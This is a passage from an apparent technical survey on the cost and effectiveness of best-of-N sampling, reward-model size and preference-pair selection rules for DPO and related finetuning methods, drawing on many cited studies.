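The reward model can also process the prompt once for all completions, if the prompt comes before the completion in its input. In the example, it would process 11,500 tokens per prompt instead of 16,000, or 28% fewer. If the prompt were a 3,000-token conversation, the number would fall from 59,200 to 14,200. Sharing the prompt this way saves the most compute when the reward model is large.

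Sorting completions by length before scoring also saves compute. Software that scores texts in batches often pads the shorter ones to the length of the longest, so Lambert recommends grouping texts of similar length. Suppose a reward model scores four completions of 200, 300, 900 and 1,000 tokens, two at a time. Pairing 200 with 1,000 and 300 with 900 makes it process 3,800 tokens, including padding. Pairing 200 with 300 and 900 with 1,000 reduces that to 2,600.

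Some serving improvements do little for this workload. *SARATHI* (2023) processes new prompts while generating other completions, so that both use the same load of the weights. This made generation up to ten times more efficient, but total throughput rose by only about 25% to 33% in tests where the model processed 28 to 50 prompt tokens for each token it generated. In the example here, the policy generates 37 tokens for each prompt token, which leaves little prompt processing to combine with generation.

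### Abandoning weak completions early

Completions that score poorly partway through often score poorly when finished, so *speculative rejection* stops generating those that are unlikely to score highest. The method, from Sun, Haider and colleagues' *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024), starts with more completions than the GPU could hold at full length. When memory is about to run out, the reward model scores the unfinished completions, and the system drops a set fraction with the lowest scores. It repeats this until the remaining completions are finished.

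In one example, Sun and colleagues scored 1,000 completions after 256 tokens and again at the end, and the two scores were clearly correlated. A perfectly chosen cutoff would have saved about 85% of the tokens and still kept the completion with the highest final score, but finding that cutoff required knowing which completion that would be.

With Llama 3 8B, the method on one GPU reached reward-model scores that ordinary best-of-N would have needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match. Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo compare the completions it selected with those from best-of-120.

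| Method | Win rate with Llama 3 8B | Win rate with Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-120 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Best-of-3,840 | 59.2% | 53.4% |
| Speculative rejection, dropping half each time | 73.6% | 55.5% |

The gain was much smaller for the instruction-tuned model, because its completions are shorter and there are fewer chances to drop any. Policies in preference finetuning are usually instruction-tuned. The comparison also used very large values of N and a basic generation function rather than an optimized serving system, so a developer who samples 16 completions is unlikely to get a similar speedup.

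The extra scoring can use up much of the saving. Suppose the developer in the example scores all 16 completions after 256 tokens and drops half. With the 8B reward model and a writing-to-reading ratio of 3, this cuts total GPU time by about 20%. With the 70B model it saves less than 2%, because the large model has to read every unfinished completion. Using a small reward model for the early cut and the large one for the final choice would avoid this.

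Early rejection also makes it harder to build preference pairs by the usual rule of pairing the highest-scoring completion with the lowest, because the lowest-scoring completions are never finished. The developer would have to finish at least one of the weak completions to use as the rejected text. In reasoning tasks, early rejection may also discard completions that begin with a mistake and would later correct it.

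### Stopping when another draw is not worth it

Sampling can also stop once a completion is good enough. Jacobson and colleagues, whose rule for one more completion appeared earlier, also give the expected gain from a whole batch. If the best completion so far outscores a share u of what the policy writes, then n more completions raise that share on average by

$$\frac{n}{n+1} - u + \frac{u^{n+1}}{n+1}.$$

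Suppose a developer has drawn eight completions and is considering eight more. If the best so far beats 80% of the policy's output, the second batch will raise that share by about 10 percentage points on average, but by less than one point if it already beats 95%.

The developer doesn't know u and has to estimate it from the scores, which removes much of the method's benefit. Jacobson and colleagues simulated the method with stored scores from 24 combinations of policy, reward model and prompt set. When delays don't matter, as in producing training data, the method matched the average rank of best-of-40 with 10% fewer completions. With u known almost exactly, it would have needed 25% fewer.

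Drawing completions one at a time could save more. If the developer knew u and stopped at the first completion whose u exceeded a fixed threshold, it would take an average of 20.5 completions to match the average rank of best-of-40, and 8.5 to match best-of-16. Jacobson and colleagues consider one-at-a-time sampling too slow for live users, but it is more practical for building a dataset, because the GPU can work on thousands of other prompts at the same time.

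Matching the average rank does not fully match quality. In the normal model with a perfect scorer, stopping after an average of 8.5 completions gives a gain of about 1.68σ, compared with 1.77σ for best-of-16. That is about what best-of-13 gives, so the real saving is closer to a third than a half. Stopping early also leaves fewer poor completions to use in preference pairs. (A later section covers other ways to vary the budget between prompts.)

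### Training the reward model and paying for labels

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, three times as many as reading. The preference examples in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* average about 1,040 tokens, including earlier turns of the conversation, so a pair has about 2,080. One pass over 100,000 such pairs takes about 1.0 × 10¹⁹ operations for an 8B reward model and 8.7 × 10¹⁹ for a 70B model. The 8B figure is close to the number of operations needed to generate all the completions in the example.

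Training a reward model can in practice take far more GPU time than this suggests. Malik and colleagues used 1,280 GPU-hours to train each 70B reward model on their own data, enough to score about 14 datasets like the one in the example with a model of that size. A developer who uses a suitable public reward model avoids this training, and one who trains a reward model can spread the GPU time over every dataset it scores.

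Human labels can cost much more than the compute. For example, if an annotator is paid $30 an hour and takes five minutes per comparison, each comparison costs $2.50, almost as much as a GPU-hour at $3. These prices are invented for illustration.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Generating and scoring the example dataset, 8B reward model | about $100 |
| Generating and scoring it, 70B reward model | about $350 |
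| Training a 70B reward model for 1,280 GPU-hours | about $3,800 |
| The earlier 300-prompt pilot, about 525 comparisons | about $1,300 |
| 100,000 human comparisons | $250,000 |

Some labels are never used in training. Llama 3's developers asked annotators how strongly they preferred one completion over the other and discarded pairs that were too similar. They also collected new comparisons in each of six rounds, so labels were a recurring expense.

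At these prices, the pilot costs more than ten times as much as the compute for the example dataset with the 8B reward model. For a policy this small, the pilot would rarely save enough GPU time to cover its cost, so the reason to run it is to avoid training on bad data. With a 400B policy, generation alone would cost about $3,400, and the pilot would save more than it cost if it showed that half the completions were unnecessary.

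## Stronger reward model or more completions: comparisons at known cost

A developer with a fixed budget can score a few completions with a strong reward model or many completions with a cheaper one. In the normal model, the selected completion's expected gain is $\rho\,\sigma\,m_N$, where ρ is the within-prompt correlation and $m_N$ the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. Let the subscript s stand for the stronger reward model and c for the cheaper one, and let $N_c$ be the larger number of completions that makes the two setups cost the same. The cheaper reward model then gives better data if

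$$\frac{\rho_c}{\rho_s} > \frac{m_{N_s}}{m_{N_c}}.$$

The left side depends only on the two reward models and the right side only on costs. The rule also applies to preference pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring completions, because the expected gap between them is twice the same quantity.

In the earlier example, an 8B policy writes 700-token completions to 300-token prompts. Generating 16 completions and scoring them with a 70B reward model takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per prompt. The same compute is enough to generate and score 89 completions with an 8B reward model. Since $m_{16}$ is 1.77 and $m_{89}$ is 2.47, the break-even ratio is 0.72. If the 70B model has ρ = 0.7, the 8B model is the better choice if its ρ is above 0.50.

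### How the price of generation moves the answer

This count weights all operations equally, although generation takes more GPU time per operation than scoring. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) had a 32B policy write 32 long solutions to a competition mathematics problem and a 1.5B reward model score them, and measured the operations and time for each step. Scoring took 2.0% as many operations as generation but only about 0.1% as much time (1.66 seconds against 1,434), so each generation operation took roughly 17 times as long.

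That ratio is probably too high for most training data. In 16-bit form, the 32B policy's weights would take up 64 of the single GPU's 80 GB, leaving little room for the caches of long completions. The time per completion fell from 273 seconds at N = 1 to 45 seconds at N = 32, then barely changed up to N = 128. For smaller policies and shorter completions, the earlier ratio of two or three is a better guide.

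The next table gives the break-even ratio for several prices and starting points. The number in brackets is how many completions the 8B reward model could score for the same total cost.

| Price of an operation in generation, relative to scoring | Against 70B with N = 4 | Against 70B with N = 16 | Against 70B with N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 (22) | 0.72 (89) | 0.80 (356) |
| 3 | 0.60 (14) | 0.77 (56) | 0.84 (224) |
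| 17 | 0.79 (6) | 0.89 (26) | 0.93 (102) |

The size of the budget affects the threshold more than the price of generation does. Tripling the price moves the N = 16 threshold only from 0.72 to 0.77. At a price of 3, if the budget covers four completions with the 70B model, the 8B model is the better choice unless its ρ is below 60% of the larger model's. If the budget covers 64, that threshold rises to 84%.

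These thresholds are easier to judge as pairwise accuracy. Suppose the 70B model correctly orders 75% of random pairs of the policy's completions. At a price of 3, the 8B model needs an accuracy of 64% to match the 70B model at N = 4, 68% at N = 16 and 70% at N = 64. It can therefore be 11 points less accurate than the 70B model at the smallest budget, but only about 5 points less accurate at the largest.

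The stronger reward model is easier to justify when completions contain long reasoning. If each completion has 8,000 tokens and the reward model reads only the prompt and a 700-token answer, generating 16 completions and scoring them with the 70B model takes as much compute as generating 21 and scoring them with the 8B model. The break-even ratio is then 0.93, so even a modest improvement in ρ justifies using the 70B model.

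Reducing the smaller reward model's compute further has little effect. *HSRM* (2026) describes a scorer that uses the internal states the policy has already computed, instead of processing the text again. It used about 100,000 times fewer operations per completion than a 7B reward model, and matched that model on school mathematics problems when the policy was large. In the example, scoring that took no compute would raise the number of completions from 56 to 83 and lower the break-even ratio from 0.77 to 0.72, so the scorer would still need 72% of the 70B model's ρ to break even.

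The rule also ignores overoptimization, which hurts the weaker reward model more because that model is always paired with the larger N. If 1% of completions have a flaw that makes both reward models score them above all unflawed completions, 15% of the winners have it at N = 16 and 43% at N = 56.

### Using the strong model only on the leaders

A developer can also use both reward models. At a price of 3, the budget for scoring 16 completions with the 70B model would also cover scoring 44 with the 8B model and rescoring the best four with the 70B model. The gains below are approximate calculations that assume ρ = 0.6 for the 8B model and 0.7 for the 70B model.

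| Setup, at about the same cost | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| 16 completions, 70B scores all | 1.24σ |
| 56 completions, 8B scores all | 1.38σ |
| 44 completions, 8B scores all, 70B rescores the top four | about 1.5σ |

The last figure assumes that the 8B model's scores contain no information about quality that the 70B model's scores lack. If the two models' errors are independent, the gain is slightly higher. Rescoring also protects against completions that only the 8B model scores too highly, since a rare flaw will seldom affect all four finalists. However, rescoring requires running both reward models, and its advantage shrinks if the 70B model is hardly better than the 8B model.

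### Measuring the difference between two reward models

The 300-pair pilot described earlier usually leaves ρ too uncertain for this decision. It is more efficient to have both reward models score the same random pairs and ask raters to judge only the pairs the models order differently. Suppose the models disagree on 20% of pairs. With 300 judgements on those pairs, the estimated difference in accuracy has a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points, compared with 5 points if raters judged 300 random pairs. Finding 300 disagreements requires scoring about 1,500 pairs, which takes little compute.

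If raters side with the 70B model on 60% of the disagreements, the 70B model is 4 points more accurate overall than the 8B model (20% × (60% − 40%)). So if the 70B model is 75% accurate, the 8B model is 71% accurate. That is above the 68% break-even point at N = 16, so the money is better spent on more completions.

A more direct test compares the two setups at their planned sizes. For each of 300 prompts, the developer samples 56 completions and asks raters to compare the 8B model's top pick from all 56 with the 70B model's top pick from the first 16. This needs about one GPU-hour at the speeds assumed earlier. The test doesn't assume normal distributions, and it would reveal a flaw that appears only with 56 completions.

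### Reward-model size and N in reinforcement learning

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, varied reward-model size and the number of completions together. They trained a 9B GLM4 policy with PPO, using reward models of 9B and 32B parameters and up to 16 completions per prompt. They also tried GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which omits PPO's separate model for estimating expected reward. The table shows average scores on MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (science), LiveCodeBench (programming), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (general knowledge). The policy averaged 50.7 before reinforcement learning.

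| Reward model | PPO, N = 4 | PPO, N = 16 | GRPO, N = 4 | GRPO, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 52.3 | 53.0 | 52.0 | 53.1 |
| 32B | 53.5 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 53.9 |

From a baseline of the 9B reward model and N = 4, switching to the 32B reward model added 1.2 points with PPO and 1.6 with GRPO, while increasing N to 16 added 0.7 and 1.1. The larger reward model also added less cost. If generation costs three times as much per operation as scoring, switching to the 32B model raises the combined cost of generation and scoring by about 64%, while increasing N to 16 raises it by 300%.

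In PPO, most of the gain from extra completions came between 1 and 4 per prompt, with smaller gains between 8 and 16. Hou and colleagues recommend about 4 or 8 completions for most tasks and also call a larger reward model cost-effective. On the four reasoning benchmarks, choosing the best of N completions at answer time improved results considerably more than training with N completions, so a developer who relies on best-of-N curves may overestimate the gain from training.

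Results differed on AlignBench, a benchmark of how well models follow human preferences. Hou and colleagues left out its mathematics and Chinese reasoning questions, so this part of their study is the closest to ordinary preference finetuning. Performance dropped significantly at 16 completions, and the smaller reward model did clearly better. They suggest that the larger one may have overfitted noise in the preference data. If so, a larger reward model would help on questions with definite answers but not necessarily on matters of taste.

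They also tested how to collect training data for a mathematics reward model. They first varied the number of solutions per question from 5 to 40 with 11,000 questions, then kept it at 40 and varied the number of questions, starting from an eighth of the set. For the same total number of solutions, more questions gave better best-of-4 and best-of-64 results than more solutions per question, and the difference was larger for best-of-64. So a developer collecting 55,000 solutions would do better with five solutions to each of 11,000 questions than with 40 to each of about 1,400.

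This evidence applies only partly to rejection sampling and DPO. PPO and GRPO train on all N completions, good and bad, and draw new ones as the policy changes, so the formula based on $m_N$ does not describe them. Hou and colleagues also increased the batch size in proportion to N, so each training step used more text. The differences are small, all the policies come from one family, and the published averages have no error ranges. The benefit may also be smaller for stronger policies. With the 32B reward model, the average gain from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a 9B policy to 1.9% for a 200B one.

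### Paying for more judgement on problems with right answers

Generative reward models add another choice, because a developer can ask for several judgements of each completion. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, priced this for models that both write solutions and judge them. Let S be the number of completions, V the number of judgements of each, and λ the length of a judgement divided by the length of a completion. The cost, in units of one completion, is

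$$S\,(1+\lambda V).$$

If each judgement is twice as long as a completion (λ = 2) and each completion gets 32 judgements, generating and judging one completion takes 65 units of compute. Eight judged completions then take as much compute as generating 520 completions without judging any.

The baseline was *majority voting*, which picks the most common final answer and needs no reward model. With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, the generative reward model matched majority voting with a quarter as many completions, but needed eight times as much compute once its judgements were counted. The next table gives the results for several models, each relative to the compute at which majority voting peaked.

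| Policy and problems | Compute needed to match majority voting | Largest reported improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8 times | 3.8%, at 128 times the compute |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | 64 times | 5.4%, at 512 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4 times | 1.7%, at 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5%, at 16 times |

Judging helped most on hard problems, where a correct answer may be too rare to win a vote. A model finetuned for judging matched the accuracy of the same model with only a prompt, using up to 16 times less compute.

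Singhi and colleagues also found the best split between completions and judgements at each compute budget $C$. The best number of completions grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of judgements per completion as $C^{0.39}$. With ten times the compute, the best split therefore has about 3.7 times as many completions and 2.5 times as many judgements of each.

Ordinary reward models look better in such comparisons because scoring with them takes so little compute. Montgomery and colleagues found that a single round of written judgements by a 32B model took 76 times as many operations as scoring with their 1.5B reward model. On the competition problems of AIME 2025, combining the small model's scores with a majority vote beat the best generative setup at budgets below about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per problem. The vote was essential to this result. With 32 completions, majority voting alone got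 66.6% right and the combination got up to 69.1%, while picking the highest-scoring completion got only 60.8%.

Developers whose prompts ask for essays or explanations cannot use this combination, because the completions have no final answers to count. They also cannot use the factor of eight as a guide, because it compares generative judging with voting on final answers. For them, the relevant comparison is between a generative reward model and an ordinary one, accounting for the compute each uses.

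Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, compared reward models of different sizes at matched compute, using them to steer a 7B policy partway through solving mathematics problems. At low budgets, frequent checks by a 1.5B reward model worked better than half as many checks by a 7B one, but at high budgets the 7B model reached a higher peak. Exploring more alternatives at each check helped little. These results agree in direction with the break-even table, in which a strong reward model becomes worth its extra compute as the budget grows.

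### A planner for imperfect judges

Fixed rules for dividing a budget can fail when the task or the judge changes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proposes a planner called SPLIT that chooses the division from a small pilot with known right answers. In its simplest case, a judge accepts or rejects each completion, and the system picks at random from those accepted. Let p be the chance that a completion is right, τ the chance that the judge accepts a right one, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The chance of accepting any given completion is $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$, and the chance of ending up with a right one is

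$$\frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so success cannot exceed the share of accepted completions that are right. With p = 0.3, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.2, success is 58% at N = 4 and 66% at N = 16, and completions beyond 16 add almost nothing. Halving f to 0.1 raises these figures to 64% and 79%. As with best-of-N, the better judge helps more at the larger N.

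Real problems differ in difficulty, and judges' mistakes are correlated, so SPLIT estimates both effects from the pilot. Iyengar tested it on published completions and verdicts for mathematics, science and programming, calibrating on half the tasks and planning for the other half. In every setting, some version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best division found in hindsight. Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

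A rule adapted from the exponents of Singhi and colleagues did about as well as the planner on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, but scored 1.2 points lower on GPQA. In another MATH test it scored about 12 points lower because it always used the most accurate policy, even when the budget was too small for one of that policy's completions. The exponents did not cause that gap. Iyengar notes that these tests concern how the rule transfers to new settings, not the original claim.

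The value of extra judgements also differed greatly between the two benchmarks. Iyengar drew judgements from eight language models and compared a majority vote of nine judgements with a single judgement.

| Problems | Gain from nine judgements instead of one |
|---|---|
| MATH-500 | between −0.3 and +0.1 points |
| GPQA, N = 4 | +1.2 points |
| GPQA, N = 16 | +3.3 points |
| GPQA, N = 64 | +4.8 points |

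On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so voting mostly confirmed shared mistakes. Using nine judgements raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of right answers by 2.6%. When extra judgements raise the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger percentage than that of right answers, a smaller share of the accepted completions is right.

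A scorer that is strong on one kind of problem can be weak on another. On MATH-500, an aggregate of many judges and reward models chose a right answer 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for the separate judges. On GPQA, the aggregate was right only about 43% of the time, less often than a single judgement. A developer whose prompts cover several domains should therefore compare reward models in each domain, because an average could hide one where the more expensive model is worse.

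SPLIT requires knowing which pilot completions are correct, so it does not apply directly to open-ended prompts, but two of its lessons do. The first is that the pilot only has to rank the possible setups correctly, so errors that affect all of them equally do no harm. On programming problems, the planner's predictions for individual setups were off by as much as 3 to 9 points on average at a given budget, but its choices lost only about 0.2 to 1.2 points. The second is that predictions about the top-scoring completion depend on the tails of the score distribution. When Iyengar predicted the success of choosing that completion on software-engineering tasks, replacing the measured tails with normal ones turned a 5-point overestimate into a 7-point underestimate. The break-even rule also assumes normal tails, so a close result is worth confirming by comparing the completions actually chosen.

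### Tests on DPO data

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* includes a direct test of reward models on open-ended preferences. The researchers sampled 16 completions from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for each of 8,000 prompts. They then used each of nine reward models to build a DPO dataset, with the highest-scoring completion as chosen and a completion of random rank as rejected. The random ranks were the same for every reward model. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained policies and three unmodified models.

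| Reward model | Parameters | Arena score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Athene | 70B | 1216 |
| Athene | 8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2 | 7B | 1204 |
| OffsetBias | 8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM | 8B | 1189 |
| *Policy before DPO* | – | 1178 |
| Skywork | 8B | 1176 |
| Skywork | 27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2 | 20B | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 | 340B | 1172 |

Each score has a 95% interval of about ±10 points. The two Athene models differ by 7 points, which on the usual scale means people would prefer the policy trained with the 70B model 51% of the time. At the lengths used in the example, using the 70B model would multiply the total cost of the data by about 3.5. The 7B InternLM2 model beat the 20B version by 31 points, and four of the nine reward models, including the largest, gave no measurable improvement over the starting policy. Scores differed by up to 33 points among reward models of 7 or 8 billion parameters,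 far more than the 7 points between the two Athene models.

The researchers did not vary N, so the test cannot show whether the 8B Athene model with more completions would have beaten the 70B one. The gain in Arena score was 31 points with the 8B model and 38 with the 70B model, a ratio of 0.82. If the gain is proportional to $\rho\,m_N$, this rough estimate favors more completions, because it is above the break-even ratio of 0.77. But the ranges around these scores are wide enough that the true ratio could be well above or well below 0.77.

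In the same experiment, pairwise accuracy on human preferences predicted the Arena results better than measures based on choosing the best of 32 completions. Results in a reward model's weakest categories were more informative than its average. These findings are tentative because the experiment covered only nine reward models and one policy, but they support checking pairwise accuracy separately for each kind of prompt when choosing a reward model.

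Adding checks instead of parameters can also improve a scorer. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) combined a preference-based reward model with correctness checks and used it to choose DPO pairs from four completions per prompt. The trained policies generally did better than those trained on pairs chosen by ArmoRM, especially on factual questions and instruction following. They also consistently beat policies trained on the dataset's original GPT-4 labels. N was again fixed, so the result shows the value of better selection but not how many extra completions would have matched it.

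At the other extreme, Xiao and colleagues built DPO data from 200 and then 400 completions per prompt, and reached the same conclusions about which completions to pair. In the normal model, that doubling increases the gain from selection by only 8%, as much as raising the reward model's ρ from 0.60 to 0.65 would.

If the strong model writes better answers than the policy, it may be more useful for generating completions than for scoring them. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that, on questions about videos, some models were no better at judging candidate answers than at answering the questions themselves. It recommends having such models answer directly, which is more accurate and takes less compute. In the example, generating 16 completions with the 8B policy and scoring them with a 70B model takes about as much compute as generating eight or nine with a 70B model and scoring them with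 the 8B reward model. Because the 70B model's completions would not come from the policy, a developer would have to test the trained policy as well as the quality of the selected text.

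## Which completions to keep, and how many prompts to cover

The value of a larger N depends on the rule for selecting completions. The comparisons so far used the best of N completions for finetuning and, as is usual, paired the highest-scoring completion with the lowest-scoring one for preference data. With that pairing rule, a large N can make the trained policy worse, but a small change to the rule restores a modest gain.

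### Winners per prompt or winners overall

*Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes two ways to choose completions for finetuning. One keeps the highest-scoring completion for each prompt. The other pools all the completions and keeps the highest-scoring ones, regardless of prompt. In Lambert's example, which has five prompts with four completions each, both keep five completions.

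| Prompt | Scores | Kept per prompt | Kept overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

Pooling raises the average score of the training data from 0.76 to 0.78 but drops prompt 5 altogether. It also treats scores as comparable across prompts, which they may not be. Adding an arbitrary 0.2 to the scores for prompt 5 would bring that prompt's best completion into the data. One remedy is to subtract each prompt's average score before pooling. In this example, the two rules then keep the same five completions.

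With a larger N, the pooled data covers fewer prompts. Suppose average scores vary as much between prompts as scores vary among completions to one prompt, and the developer keeps as many completions as there are prompts. The calculated share of prompts with at least one kept completion is then about half at N = 4 and 36% at N = 16. Generating more completions mostly adds second and third selections for prompts that already score well.

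A developer can also keep several completions per prompt. In the normal model, the top two of 16 completions score on average 1.53 standard deviations above the prompt's average. Sampling eight completions for each of twice as many prompts and keeping the best one per prompt takes the same compute and yields the same number of training examples, with an average score of 1.42 standard deviations. Doubling the number of prompts therefore lowers the average score by only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

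### Highest against lowest in DPO

Xiao and colleagues tested how well the usual rule for choosing preference pairs works as N grows. They sampled completions to UltraFeedback prompts from four policies, two built on Llama 3 8B and two on Mistral 7B, and scored them with the ArmoRM reward model. They then trained the policies with DPO and evaluated them on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions on which a language model judges each answer against one from a reference model. The *length-controlled* win rate adjusts for the judge's tendency to prefer longer answers.

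Llama 3 8B Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 23.8% before DPO. After DPO on highest-against-lowest pairs, it scored as follows.

| Completions per prompt (N) | 2 | 5 | 20 | 60 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate | 31.9% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 43.0% | 42.0% |

Going from two completions to five added 13 points, and going from five to 400 took away three. If each judgement were a plain win or loss, the margin of error on each figure would be about 3.5 points, so the location of the peak is uncertain. Of the other three policies, one fluctuated, one declined, and one improved slightly before declining.

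To find a better rule, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 completions per prompt and marked seven positions in the scores: the lowest, the highest, the average, and the points one and two standard deviations above and below the average. These positions can be paired in 21 ways. They trained each of the four policies on every pairing, then repeated 11 of the runs for Llama 3 8B Instruct with 400 completions. The table shows the length-controlled win rates from those 11 runs.

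| Rejected completion | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: 2 standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 standard deviations below average | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| 1 standard deviation below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Average | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 standard deviation above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| 2 standard deviations above | 28.4% | – |

Rejecting a completion about two standard deviations below the average score, instead of the lowest-scoring one, gained 7 points in one column and 11 in the other. The choice between the two chosen completions mattered much less, as long as the rejected one scored no higher than average. The decline at large N seems to come mainly from the choice of rejected completion. Replacing the highest-scoring completion failed to help in some rows, but it should have helped in all of them if overoptimization were the main cause.

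The two-standard-deviation target doesn't need to be exact, since choosing the highest-scoring completion and rejecting an average one did almost as well. The pairs seem to need a clear difference in quality, but not a rejected completion that is extremely bad.

Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, because pairing the highest-scored completion with the lowest-scored one gave the lowest training loss but not the best policy. They argue that a very large score gap saturates the loss and leaves little to learn. That argument can apply only indirectly, since the standard DPO loss doesn't include the reward model's scores.

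Another possible explanation is that the worst of 400 completions is text the policy almost never generates. Eliminating the worst 1 in 400 completions would change only 0.25% of the policy's output. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai et al., 2025) proves that, for an idealized policy, a DPO step changes the probabilities only of completions that appear in the pairs. Real policies also generalize to similar text. In an experiment with a single pair, a completion close in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. Even so, training on pairs built from very rare failures may do little to correct common ones.

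### The worst of five against the best of N

Xiao and colleagues propose taking the rejected completion from a random five and the chosen one from all N. They describe the worst of the five as a stand-in for a completion two standard deviations below average. In the normal model, the worst of five is on average only 1.16 standard deviations below, but their results suggest the difference hardly matters.

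The next table shows how far apart the chosen and rejected scores lie under three rules, calculated in standard deviations from the normal model.

| Rule | N = 5 | N = 20 | N = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest against lowest | 2.3 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| Highest of N against lowest of five | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Highest against a random other | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

With the worst-of-five rule, all four policies improved as N rose from 5 to 200, except that Llama 3 8B Instruct dropped slightly between 100 and 200. With a Skywork reward model, the results rose and then leveled off.

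The gain was small for the number of completions it took. Xiao and colleagues compared their results for Llama 3 8B Instruct with those Meng, Xia and Chen published for highest-against-lowest pairs at N = 5. The comparison includes SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, and Arena-Hard, a second benchmark that uses a language model as judge.

| Method | N | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, plain win rate | Arena-Hard |
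|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, highest against lowest (published) | 5 | 48.2% | 47.5% | 35.2% |
| DPO, highest against lowest | 400 | 42.0% | 42.0% | 34.5% |
| DPO, Xiao and colleagues' method | 400 | 49.1% | 50.2% | 37.3% |
| SimPO, highest against lowest (published) | 5 | 53.7% | 47.5% | 36.5% |

Generating 80 times as many completions raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.9 points over the published result, or by 3.9 points over Xiao and colleagues' own result at N = 5. The 49.1% matches the earlier run that rejected the completion nearest to two standard deviations below average, so it probably doesn't come from the worst-of-five rule. At the speeds assumed in the earlier cost example, generating and scoring completions for 60,000 prompts would take about 10 GPU-hours at N = 5 and more than 800 at N = 400. Changing the training loss at N = 5 raised the length-controlled win rate, though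 not the plain win rate, more than the extra completions did.

### Keeping every clear pair

Sixteen completions make 120 pairs, of which highest-against-lowest uses one. Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, keep every pair with a large enough score gap. For scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, a pair enters the data if

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_i - r_j}{\tau}\right) > \eta,$$

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, τ is a scaling constant and η is the threshold. With τ = 1, the left side is the predicted chance that a judge prefers the first completion.

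In the stale bread example, a threshold of 0.90 keeps only B over C. Lowering it to 0.85 adds D over C, and lowering it further to 0.80 adds B over A. If 16 completions had the same spread of scores as those four, about 19 of the 120 pairs would pass at 0.90, about 32 at 0.85 and about 45 at 0.80.

Khaki and colleagues tested the rule on a finetuned Llama 2 7B with 16 completions per prompt, two sets of prompts and two 6.9B reward models. They evaluated the results on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers in two-turn conversations, and on an earlier version of AlpacaEval. RS-DPO did best throughout, followed by pairing the highest-scoring completion with the lowest-scoring one. Finetuning on the winners alone did poorly, and pairing the winner with a random other completion did not beat the starting policy on MT-Bench. They attribute the failure of random pairing to picks that were nearly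 as good as the winner. This explanation is compatible with the good results Xiao and colleagues got from average completions, because an average completion is rarely close to the best of several hundred.

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 improved the results, while lowering it again to 0.80 slightly worsened them in two cases. The threshold also changes how much data the policy trains on. RS-DPO used many more pairs than the other rules, so part of its advantage may come from longer training. That advantage is still useful to a developer who has already generated and scored 16 completions per prompt, because the additional pairs require no further generation or scoring. However, the additional pairs give more weight to prompts with widely spread scores, and a prompt whose completions all score alike contributes no pairs.

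### Sampling both completions from nearer the top

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, take a different approach, called RSO. They want both members of a pair to resemble the output of the policy that DPO is trying to reach, instead of the output of the starting policy. That target policy gives more probability to a completion the higher its score, with a parameter β that controls how strongly. (This is the β in the reinforcement-learning objective from which DPO derives.)

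The procedure samples 64 completions, then considers them one at a time and accepts a completion with score r with probability

$$e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among those not yet accepted. It stops at eight completions, and a reward model then labels pairs of them. With β = 0.5, completion B from the bread example has a 100% chance of acceptance, D 20%, A 5% and C less than 1%. Once B is in, D has the highest remaining score and the next pass is sure to accept it. A β near zero keeps only the highest scores, while a very large β accepts completions at random. Liu and colleagues recommend a small β only if the reward model is accurate and robust.

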